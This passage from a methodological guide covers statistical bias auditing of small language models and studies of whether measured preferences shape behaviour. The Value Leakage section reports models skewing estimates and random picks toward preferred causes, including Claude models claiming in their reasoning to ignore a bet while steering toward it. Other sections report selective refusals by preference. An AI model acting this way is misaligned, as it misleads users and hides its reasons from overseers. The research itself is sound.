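| 25% | 16% | 43% |
| 55% | 5% | 17% |

Nobody knows which row applies to small language models. If most of these models lean at least slightly in most categories, false positives matter less than overestimates of how far they lean.

### Three ways to correct for many tests

Suppose five of the audit's 40 p-values are below 0.05: 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0031, 0.009 and 0.012. Without correction, the auditor would report five biases.

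For 40 tests, the Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by 40, so a p-value has to be below 0.00125 to count as significant. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first one that is above its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of getting any false positives across the whole set of tests to 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exact rule. With m tests and a chosen rate q, find the largest rank r for which

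p(r) ≤ (r / m) × q

and flag that result and all those with smaller p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0031 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |

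Bonferroni and Holm flag one category, and Benjamini-Hochberg flags three. If the second p-value had been 0.003, it would have exceeded its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg would still have flagged that category because the third p-value is within its limit.

Holm never flags fewer results than Bonferroni and offers the same protection against false positives, so it is usually the better choice, though the gain is small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared correction methods in simulations for evalstats, a free statistics package for AI tests. With yes-or-no data, Bonferroni identified the best of several conditions 21.0% of the time, Holm 21.9% and Benjamini-Hochberg 26.0%.

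Holm suits a public accusation, where one false claim would damage the audit or the model's maker. Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening, which produces a list of categories to retest. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends Benjamini-Hochberg for exploratory work because it misses fewer real effects, and Ajayi and colleagues used it when they tested many ladders at once. Testing at 0.05 without correction is reasonable only for a comparison the auditor chose before seeing any answers.

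Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and for a form of positive dependence. If an audit compares 40 groups with the same reference group, an error in the reference group's utility affects every comparison. False positives then tend to occur together, so one audit might contain none and another a dozen.

The correction also doesn't make a single, barely significant result more reliable, because with only one test it leaves the p-value unchanged. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, estimates that, under reasonable assumptions, there is no real effect in at least 26% of cases where a single experiment gives p = 0.047.

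### Deciding which tests to count

The set of tests that a correction covers is called a family, and changing the family can change which results pass. Suppose the auditor adds 40 easy questions to the example, such as whether the model would rather save a hundred people than one. Their p-values will all be close to zero, so the five original results move to ranks 41 to 45 of 80. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit at rank 45 is 0.028, and all five categories now pass. Splitting the 40 categories into five families of eight would also loosen the Bonferroni correction, raising its limit to 0.00625.

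*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly proposes grouping tests by the claims they support instead of by convenience. Of the 16 tests behind its main claims, seven were significant before the Holm correction and six after it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which describes an audit tool for hiring software, puts all of an audit's tests into one family, with up to 90 tests in its example.

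If a result in any of the 40 categories could lead to the headline "model is biased against some group", all 40 tests belong in the family. If the auditor tests five models and will highlight whichever looks worst, the family has 200 tests. It should exclude easy questions whose answers nobody doubts.

The count should also include outcome measures the auditor tried and dropped. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) studied how three models responded to users with different Chilean names in nine kinds of task. That makes 27 combinations of model and task before choosing whether to measure tone, vocabulary or content. They advise choosing the measures in advance, because reporting only those that show a difference produces false positives.

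### Why 200 answers can be worth 12

Every correction assumes that the p-values are right to begin with. They are often far too small because the auditor has counted repeated answers to the same prompt as separate evidence. Each prompt has quirks of wording that push all its repeats in the same direction. If an audit collects n answers, with k repeats per prompt and a correlation of ρ between repeats, it contains as much information as

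n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. For ten prompts with 20 repeats each and a correlation of 0.8, this is 200 / 16.2, or about 12.

| Prompts | Repeats of each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 48 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. Arawjo measured a median of about 0.75 in benchmark results from six mostly small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0, where repeats are nearly identical, the correlation would be close to 1.

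Ignoring the correlation between answers to the same prompt can produce more false positives than ignoring the number of categories. Suppose a model has no overall preference in any of the 40 categories, but individual prompts lean one way or the other. With ten prompts and 20 repeats, treating the answers as independent makes the standard error four times too small. Roughly 25 of the categories (63%) would appear significant, and about 17 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

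The simplest remedy is to average the repeats for each prompt and treat the ten averages as ten data points. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did something similar on a much larger scale. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into thousands of sentences and asked 16 models to label each one. Every sentence contained enough evidence to determine the right label regardless of the name, so any change in the label when the name changed was a bias. With three languages and four styles of prompt, the audit produced about 1.9 billion data points.

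With 784 million data points, almost any difference would be statistically significant. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore averaged the data points for each politician, about 800,000 of them, into one score before testing, which reduced the sample size to 984. The models still favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. For every significant result, the researchers also reported an effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

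Even 984 may overstate the amount of independent evidence. The 108 far-left politicians came from 33 parties, and party membership determined who counted as far left. If the models treat members of the same party alike, the amount is closer to the number of parties.

### Intervals for small samples

Many audits have fewer than 100 data points when the auditor counts prompts instead of answers. Common methods for calculating confidence intervals can fail at that size. Arawjo simulated test results with known true averages and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true average. The table shows the results for yes-or-no data.

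| Data points | Bootstrap interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% |

The bootstrap fails because it can only resample the answers the auditor has seen. If a model picks X 98% of the time, 15 answers will all be X in about three audits out of four. Every resample is then identical, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval (1927) for the same answers runs from 80% to 100%.

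The worked exchange rate of 4.4 to 1 comes from 14 picks out of 20. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 48% to 85%, which corresponds to exchange rates between 0.9 to 1 and 20 to 1.

For data that can take any value from 0% to 100%, such as prompt averages, Arawjo recommends calculating a standard t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back. In simulations with 15 data points, this interval contained the true average 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the bootstrap. The simulations did not cover exchange rates. A bootstrap of an exchange rate is more reliable if it resamples thousands of different questions, but an audit with ten prompts has a small sample no matter how many answers it collects.

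An AI grader can add false positives. If it grades answers about one group slightly more harshly, collecting more answers makes the spurious difference more statistically significant. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, the risk was highest when the grader's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers usually call "almost perfect". People can grade a random subset of the answers to estimate the grader's error and correct the results. The evalstats package requires at least 15 human grades for this correction.

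### Testing the wrong hypothesis

Even a precise, properly corrected test can mislead if it uses the wrong baseline. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain why named people had succeeded or failed. A group's score was the probability the model gave to effort and ability, minus the probability it gave to luck and difficulty. They tested whether each group's score differed from zero. But a model that credited everyone's success equally to ability would produce significant scores for every group without any bias between them. To show that a model treats men and women differently, the auditor has to test the difference between their scores.

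The same kind of error affects audits of intersectional bias, in which a model treats people with a combination of identities differently from what their separate identities would predict. Many audits flag a combination if it lies further from the average than either identity does alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) points out that two ordinary biases can meet this condition just by adding up. Suppose a model rates women three points above average on anxiety and Muslims four points above average on depression. By Pythagoras's theorem, a Muslim woman is then five points from the average, further than either identity alone, even though the combination has no effect of its own.

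Researchers measured the common rule's false positives on 150 datasets built from the answers of three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B. The datasets kept the effect of each separate identity but contained no effects of combinations, so every flagged combination was a false positive. The rule flagged at least one combination in every dataset, and on average 66.1 of the 738 combinations. A valid test at the 0.05 level with no correction for multiple comparisons would have flagged about 37. The rule did worse because its significance test checks for any effect of identity, including the separate effects that the datasets kept.

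Another published method fits a regression to each questionnaire item and applies a Bonferroni correction. It also flagged every dataset when it used ordinary standard errors, which assume that answers about every group are equally noisy. It flagged only 3.3% of them when it used standard errors that let the noise differ between groups.

Rahul and colleagues propose a test that predicts the effect of each combination of identities by adding up the effects of the separate identities, then measures how far the actual effect is from that prediction. It flagged an average of 0.09 combinations per dataset. In other datasets, it found 84% of the effects the researchers had planted, while the common rule found 32% even after they repaired its significance test.

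Whole-number answers can cause false alarms in all these methods. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the combination seems to have an extra effect of its own. On rounded data, the new test gave a false alarm in 20% of datasets, or 40% by the stricter count in the preregistered plan. The four versions of published methods that were tested did so in 73% to 100%.

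On the real answers of 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, the new test flagged an average of 22 combinations per model and the common rule flagged 52. Only about nine appeared on both lists. The most consistent effects involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation, but some were tiny. For example, a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower on a 0-to-21 anxiety scale than their separate identities predicted.

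### What an audit could have missed

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest bias an audit would probably have found. With 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, this effect is about 2.8 standard errors. For a forced choice near an even split, the standard error is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of independent answers. The table gives the smallest detectable lean away from 50%, in percentage points.

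| Independent answers | One test | Bonferroni for 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 29 |
| 200 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Correcting for 40 tests roughly doubles the number of answers needed to detect the same lean. If a model picks X 52% of the time, an auditor would need about 4,900 independent answers to detect the lean with one test and 10,300 with 40. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, 10,300 requests of average length in each of 40 categories would cost about $330. Writing thousands of different prompts for each category would take much more effort than sending them.

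Low statistical power can hide an effect that is present in nearly every model. In the audit by Rahul and colleagues, no combination involving caste was significant in more than four of the 13 models, because few of the invented people had any given caste. They left out 47 combinations of caste and class for lack of data. When they changed only the caste and class in the same descriptions, they found a combined effect in 12 of the 13 models.

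An audit should state its minimum detectable effect even when it finds a bias, because readers need that figure to interpret the results that show no bias, such as most of the opioid results in Young and Matthews's medical audit.

### Showing that a bias is negligible

A non-significant result does not show that a model is fair, because the sample may have been too small to detect a bias. Correcting for multiple tests makes a bias even easier to miss. An auditor needs an equivalence test to claim that a bias is negligible.

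The usual equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest bias that would not matter. One significance test then checks whether the bias is below the upper end of the margin, and another checks whether it is above the lower end. If both are significant at 0.05, the auditor can conclude that the bias is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. For example, if a model picks X 51% of the time and the margin is three points on either side of 50%, the whole interval around 51% must lie between 47% and 53%.

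| Independent answers | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45.2% to 56.8% | No | Not shown |
| 2,400 | 49.3% to 52.7% | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 50.7% to 51.3% | Yes | Yes |

The bias in the last row is statistically significant but negligible by the chosen standard. The audit has established very little about the case in the first row.

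The margin is a judgment about harm, so the auditor should set it before seeing the data. In the worked example, a lean of three points is an exchange rate of about 1.2 to 1. That might be tolerable in a story generator but not in software that sorts a million job applications. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin the data would support instead of choosing one. For the middle row, this is 2.7 points, and readers can decide whether a bias of that size matters.

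Showing equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out rules for checking claims that a model works as well after compression, which makes models smaller and cheaper to run. Under these rules, a claim counts as underpowered rather than false if the original test had too few questions to show equivalence within two percentage points. Facchini's comparison of GPT-4.1 a year apart had a similar limit. It could rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations in five of the nine biases, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 in any.

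In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) combined most of these methods. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, none of them the cheapest in its maker's range. The applications for jobs, loans and medical triage differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models gave Black applicants higher ratings but ranked some minority applicants lower in side-by-side comparisons.

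They then checked how small an effect they could exclude. Black applicants still received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. The equivalence bound was 0.084, just below the 0.090 found in the earlier study. In hiring, extra data allowed them to exclude a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's 0.067 positions. In lending and triage, the data were too imprecise to exclude a penalty that large.

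These margins came from the earlier study's results, so passing the test shows only that the effects are smaller than previously reported, and they could still be harmful. The researchers also planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect them. It estimated a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a planted bias of 0.10 was 0.08, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero.

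### Inflated estimates and fresh prompts

Biases that pass a significance test tend to be overestimated, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to pass. In Colquhoun's simulations, the true effect was 1.0 and the average significant estimate was 1.14, even with power of 78%. The overestimate grows quickly as power falls.

Suppose a model picks X 55% of the time and the auditor collects 200 independent answers. The audit will detect the bias in only about 29% of attempts, and when it does, the measured share will average about 59%. This overestimate raises the calculated exchange rate from 1.4 to 1.9 if the slope is 0.5, and from 5.9 to 26 if the slope is 0.1.

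The same thing happens when readers pick the most striking number from a large table. The ratios of 7,000 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 to 1 for GPT-5 Mini became well known because they stood out among results for many models and groups. A new audit would probably find less extreme ratios, even if both preferences are real.

The best remedy is to confirm flagged categories on new prompts and publish the estimate from those prompts alone. Confirmation also removes most false positives. In the example with four real preferences, 36% of the significant results were false. If the auditor retests those categories with the same power and requires a significant result in the same direction, fewer than 2% of the results that pass will be false. The second stage also needs a milder correction. With five categories left to test, the Bonferroni limit is 0.01 instead of 0.00125.

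The new prompts have to present the same content for every group. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, ratings appeared to shift against Black applicants by 0.32 points when the researchers reworded the instructions. But the Black and White names were on different applications, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

Rahul and colleagues reran five of their models on 5,000 newly invented people. Only about half of the flagged combinations reappeared, although the researchers' test had limited the chance of any false positive to a nominal 5%. The three strongest combinations reappeared in all five models when the researchers analysed individual questionnaire items. In most models, however, the lower anxiety ratings for queer transgender people weakened or vanished when the researchers reworded the prompts. Confirmation prompts should therefore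 differ from the originals in wording as well as in the people they describe.

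## Whether a measured preference carries over to real tasks

A bias that reappears on fresh prompts has still been shown only on a questionnaire. To test whether it carries over to the model's ordinary work, an auditor can change the deployment context, which is the task the model is performing when it makes the choice. An auditor can also give the model work that doesn't ask for its preferences and check whether they still affect the result.

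### A huge audit with one kind of prompt

In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham report what may be the largest preference audit of a small model. They sent GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. Each question named two places and asked, for example, which was safer or had better bread, and the model had to reply with a single name. The audit used 311 such comparisons and covered 197 countries as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods. France ranked first for bread and for artistic people, while most African countries ranked low in both categories and for having smart people. Kerche and colleagues conclude that a bias towards rich, Western places is intrinsic to generative AI.

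When the researchers repeated an identical query at a temperature of 0.1, the model gave the same reply 97% of the time. Trhlik and colleagues describe this figure as agreement when the order of the options was reversed, but the paper reports it for identical queries. When the researchers did reverse the order, about 16% of country comparisons ended in a refusal or a tie, and a tie usually meant that the answer had changed with the order. Every model they tested also had some intransitive preferences.

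GPT-4o mini's answers differed from those of the larger GPT-4o only 3% of the time, but that comparison used a single question, about which country is friendlier to LGBTQ+ people. Published rankings exist on that subject, so the two models may agree less on subjects without such rankings, like bread.

All of these checks kept the same task, a standalone question with an instruction to pick one place. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT in its ordinary web interface for the best country in the world, it discussed several criteria and did not pick a country.

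### The same choice inside five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues repeated a smaller version of this audit, varying the task. They used 15 countries and six questions. Four were about taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were about the more factual topics of democracy and life expectancy. At the top of the prompt, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. After the options, they told it to reason within that task before choosing. A fifth, "neutral" version contained only the question. Across this experiment and a second one on utilities, they collected over 1.2 million choices from five models.

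The researchers ran 60 tests per model, one for each question and pair of contexts, to check whether the model's choices between countries differed between the two contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of the tests were significant, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt and 5% for changing the temperature.

Chance alone should produce about 5%, so temperature had no detectable effect. The 10% for paraphrasing is three tests out of 30, which would happen by chance about one time in five. The effect of context is much too large to be due to chance.

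The second experiment fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in one of seven world regions, gaining a sum of money or saving a hundred elephants. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the order within categories such as human life and animals was much less stable.

| Model | Country tests that changed with context | Outcomes that changed rank between some contexts | Median shift in exchange rate |
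|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 3.68 times |

For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the exchange rate in all five contexts and divided the largest by the smallest. These ratios, shown in the last column, average 2.47.

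Their exchange rate differs from the one in Arctotherium's audit. They set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's, without fitting a curve to numbers of lives. A modest shift on their measure can be a large shift on Arctotherium's. Suppose saving one person from X has a utility of 2.0, and saving one from Y has a utility of 1.26 in one context and 1.8 in another. The ratio of utilities shifts by a factor of 1.4. On Arctotherium's measure, with a slope of 0.5, the number of people from Y who equal one from X falls from 4.4 to 1.5, a factor of 2.9.

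Dividing one utility by another also produces some very large shifts that mean little. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.02, every rate with that outcome in the denominator rises tenfold, although the model's choices have barely changed. This probably explains many of the most extreme results. For one pair in ten, Llama 3.1 8B's rate shifted by a factor of at least 21.

### Was the small model really the most stable?

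Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest figure in every column of the table, and Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability. But other results from the study make it doubtful that small models give the same answer in every context.

Between contexts, Llama 3.1 8B's outcomes moved an average of 2.7 places in the ranking, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 2.6. Yet only 12% of Llama's moves were significant, compared with 33% of Claude's. Llama's choices were probably less decisive, so the test could not distinguish most of its moves from noise. On human life, the category that matters most for the disputed exchange rates, Llama's rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.80, tied for the lowest of the five models.

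The country test may also understate changes in small models. It used only decisions that stayed the same when the options swapped places, about 80% of the total. A model with a stronger position bias would leave fewer usable decisions, making a significant result less likely.

Context can also change choices that don't depend on values. Llama 3.1 8B's choices on life expectancy changed significantly in four of ten pairs of contexts, while its choices on which country has more beautiful people changed in none. A country's life expectancy is the same whether one is writing an essay or a Reddit post, so the context must have changed how accurately the model recalled it, or how the model guessed when recall failed.

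Trhlik and colleagues left out models below about 8 billion parameters because Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherent preferences emerge only above some level of capability. That reason is weaker now that Ajayi and colleagues have found that Ministral 3B kept steps in order more often than GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Because of the exclusion, the study can't show whether very small models follow context less, because they take in less of the prompt, or more, because they react to surface wording. The study also has controls for paraphrasing and temperature only for Llama 3.3 70B. Without them for the 8-billion-parameter model, we can't tell how much of its 25% reflects the task and how much would appear after any rewording.

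### Why the neutral prompt is also a context

The results don't support treating answers to the bare question (the neutral version) as the model's real opinion and answers in other contexts as distortions. All five models ranked the richer countries of the Global North higher in the neutral version than they did on average across contexts, and all five moved towards the Global South in the video blog. In the utility experiment, the neutral version was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after Reddit. The models' written reasoning in the neutral version was also distinctive, with a formal, essay-like style and more hedging than in any other context.

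A model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is producing, and a bare question with two lettered options probably resembles an exam or a survey. Removing the task therefore replaces the context with one that few users ever create. The exchange rates reported by Arctotherium and by Mazeika and colleagues all come from this setting.

For a model's maker, the more useful figure is how often the model picks an option across real tasks, weighted by how common each task is. For example, a model might pick X 70% of the time in a bare question, 55% when sorting messages and 50% when writing. If those make up 10%, 60% and 30% of its relevant choices, it picks X 55% of the time overall.

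The model's preferences may stay fixed while its guess about what the user wants changes. A video blog script speaks in the user's voice, so the model may pick what it thinks such a person would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. The distinction matters for defining a preference, but a reader of the finished script gets the same text either way. This explanation is also less reassuring for choices that shouldn't depend on the audience. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in any other setting.

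### Short answers and long ones

A model's measured preferences can depend on the length of its answer as well as on the task. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five families of models with seven to nine billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models gave short answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes food without asking. Each possible action had values attached, so the models' choices produced a ranking of 301 values. The models then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the most important, and the order of the arguments gave a second ranking.

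The two rankings correlated only weakly. Training the models as assistants modestly improved the agreement. Rankings from answers with five arguments also differed from those with ten or twenty.

Noise explains some of this. Even if two measures reflect exactly the same preference, their correlation can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the limit is 0.63. OLMo 7B's long answers were inconsistent from one sample to the next, so its weak correlation is hard to interpret. The order of arguments is also an indirect measure, because a writer may open with the most obvious point instead of the most important one. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that a small model's one-word choices predict what it will emphasise in an essay.

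### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in three kinds of behaviour. They first measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. Pairwise choices and a direct ranking agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

The models' advice followed these preferences. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the resulting ranking correlated with the model's own at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The pairwise result is weaker evidence than the high correlations suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences.

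Refusals are better evidence, since nobody asked the models to refuse selectively. All five refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who received a polite refusal could not tell that the model would have answered if the question had been about a different charity.

The models' preferences mostly did not affect their accuracy. The models answered yes-or-no reading questions from the BoolQ benchmark, and the prompt said that correct answers would earn money for a named entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. For the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

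Preferences made no detectable difference on longer tasks with software tools. But this test compared only the five most and five least preferred entities, on 53 general assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks, with five runs of each combination. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, the test could detect only differences of at least roughly 5 percentage points on the assistant tasks and 10 on the cybersecurity tasks, so it would have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

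### Preferred outcomes as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether preferences motivate a model. After fitting utilities for seven models, they had each one write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. They told the model that its text was entered in a competition and that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcome.

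Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The judges could detect better writing. Texts written after a plea for maximum effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and texts written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. The models also responded to the sponsor's cause when it was harmful enough. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no stated cause.

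This last result complicates the conclusion that preferences don't motivate models, because an aversion to funding harm is also a preference, and it did affect the work. Three of the four sets of outcomes in the main test involved saving people or animals, so even the low-ranked outcomes were good. The experiment shows that models don't write better to save a thousand people than to save a few, but it is weaker evidence about outcomes a model would rather prevent.

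Each combination of model and task had 300 pairs, and after correction for 28 tests, a win rate had to reach about 59% to be statistically significant. The study could therefore have missed a small effect in a single small model such as GPT-5.4 mini or Qwen3.5 9B, but not one as large as the effect of asking for effort.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures effort separately from quality by having a judge model score effort and by counting the tokens in each reply. It also has models choose between two tasks, which tests whether they like the work itself instead of a reward for it.

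### When preferences leak into answers

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects by using tasks in which the answer itself brings about the outcome. In one, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a threshold will send a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Other prompts swap the two causes. An unbiased model's estimates would send the donation to the good cause half the time.

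The bias score is twice the amount by which the share of estimates favoring the good cause exceeds one half. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates favored the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet while they revised the estimate until it crossed the threshold. Qwen3.6 35B A3B often openly discussed aiming for the good cause.

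Another task tested preferences closer to personal taste. Models rated 100 leisure activities, and in separate conversations a group of friends asked them to pick between two of the activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity, so its bias followed its stated preferences, unlike GPT-4o mini's habit of answering "heads". Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because it often decided what the digits meant after reading them. A coin-flip tool reduced it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

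The ratings may partly reflect the models' judgments of what is good for the user, since the two were highly correlated. Steering someone away from a dangerous activity is different from imposing a taste on them, although the friends had asked for neither.

An exploratory test measured effort by counting how many times a model tried to send money to a named recipient with a tool that always failed. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked the recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With about 15 recipients, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so only the Claude result is reasonably secure.

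These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. In a writing competition, a model can help a preferred cause only by writing better, which it is already trying to do, but it can shift an estimate or a supposedly random pick towards the preferred outcome without the answer looking any worse. Preferences therefore seem most likely to matter where the model has discretion and nobody can easily check the answer.

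### Which results cover small models

| Study | Small models tested | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kerche and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Choices between places |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral Small 4 in the commercial sense | Choices inside writing tasks |
| Nair and Wang | All five families | Order of arguments in long answers |
| Zhou and Ackerman | GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.5 9B | Quality of writing |
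| Betley and colleagues | Qwen3.6 35B A3B, with few active parameters | Estimates tied to a donation |
| Slama and colleagues | None that can be identified | Advice, refusals and accuracy |

Slama and colleagues call their models "frontier" and don't name them. The random-choice and money-transfer results come from large models too. The evidence that preferences affect behaviour therefore comes mostly from large models, while the best evidence that they don't includes results from two small ones. This doesn't show that small models are safer, because the studies also used different tasks.

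### Does a preference with no effect on behaviour matter?

Zhou and Ackerman argue that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern if they don't motivate the model. On this view, GPT-5 Mini's 4.35 to 1 ratio between women and men does no harm if the model works equally hard for everyone.

The argument is strong against the fear that a model will secretly pursue its favourite outcomes. It is weaker for small models in ordinary use, because many of them, such as the decision models built on Qwen, are deployed to make short choices. Such a model can do harm without any motivation, because choosing one applicant over another for a bad reason is already harmful behaviour.

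However, this reply establishes less than it seems to, because a real decision includes information beyond the groups, which are almost all that a questionnaire about whose life to save contains. The table shows how the earlier 70% lean towards X, a utility gap of 0.74, changes when Y's application is better, assuming that the whole preference carries over and that both standard deviations are 1.

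| How much better Y's application is | Picks X without the bias | Picks X with the bias | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 1 | 24% | 43% | 19 points |
| 2 | 8% | 19% | 11 points |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1% | Under 1 point |

The bias matters most in close cases and almost disappears in clear ones, so it affects a program that ranks a thousand similar applications more than one that filters out obvious spam.

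A measured preference may not carry over to real tasks at all. Claude Haiku 4.5's exchange rates strongly favoured Black lives over white ones. The few notable differences in Young and Matthews's medical audit, which included Haiku, were in the same direction. But the differences in pain ratings were almost all close to zero, so Haiku's exchange rates would have been a very poor predictor of its pain ratings.

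Medicine may be a favourable case, because the notes contain a lot of relevant detail and developers have good reason to train against racial bias there. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, found differences of a few percentage points when small models made hiring and loan decisions. No one appears to have run the most direct test, which would measure a small model's exchange rates between groups, then check whether it selects the groups it ranks highly when given a sorting task.

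## Reaching a verdict in an audit

An auditor has to turn these separate checks into one verdict on each suspected bias. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the hypotheses, the family of tests, the smallest lean that would matter and the rule for reaching a verdict.
2. Rerun a small set of identical prompts to measure the noise floor.
3. Swap the order and labels of the options, and try a second wording.
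4. Test every category and correct for the number of tests.
5. Retest the flagged categories on fresh questions in several new wordings.
6. Test the categories that pass in the task the model performs for its users.

### Why the cheap checks come first

Running a cheap check first can save money because it sometimes ends the inquiry. Suppose swapping the options costs $10 and explains away one suspected bias in five, while a realistic test of the deployed task costs $2,000 in staff time and explains away half. Swapping first costs 10 + 0.8 × 2,000 = $1,610 on average, while starting with the realistic test costs 2,000 + 0.5 × 10 = $2,005. The auditor should start with the check that has the lowest cost relative to its chance of ending the inquiry.

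The later checks also depend on the earlier ones, since auditors can't choose a sample size without knowing how noisy the answers are. Lin warns that changing the order of the stages in such a study has consequences, though researchers may need to revise an early stage after seeing a late result.

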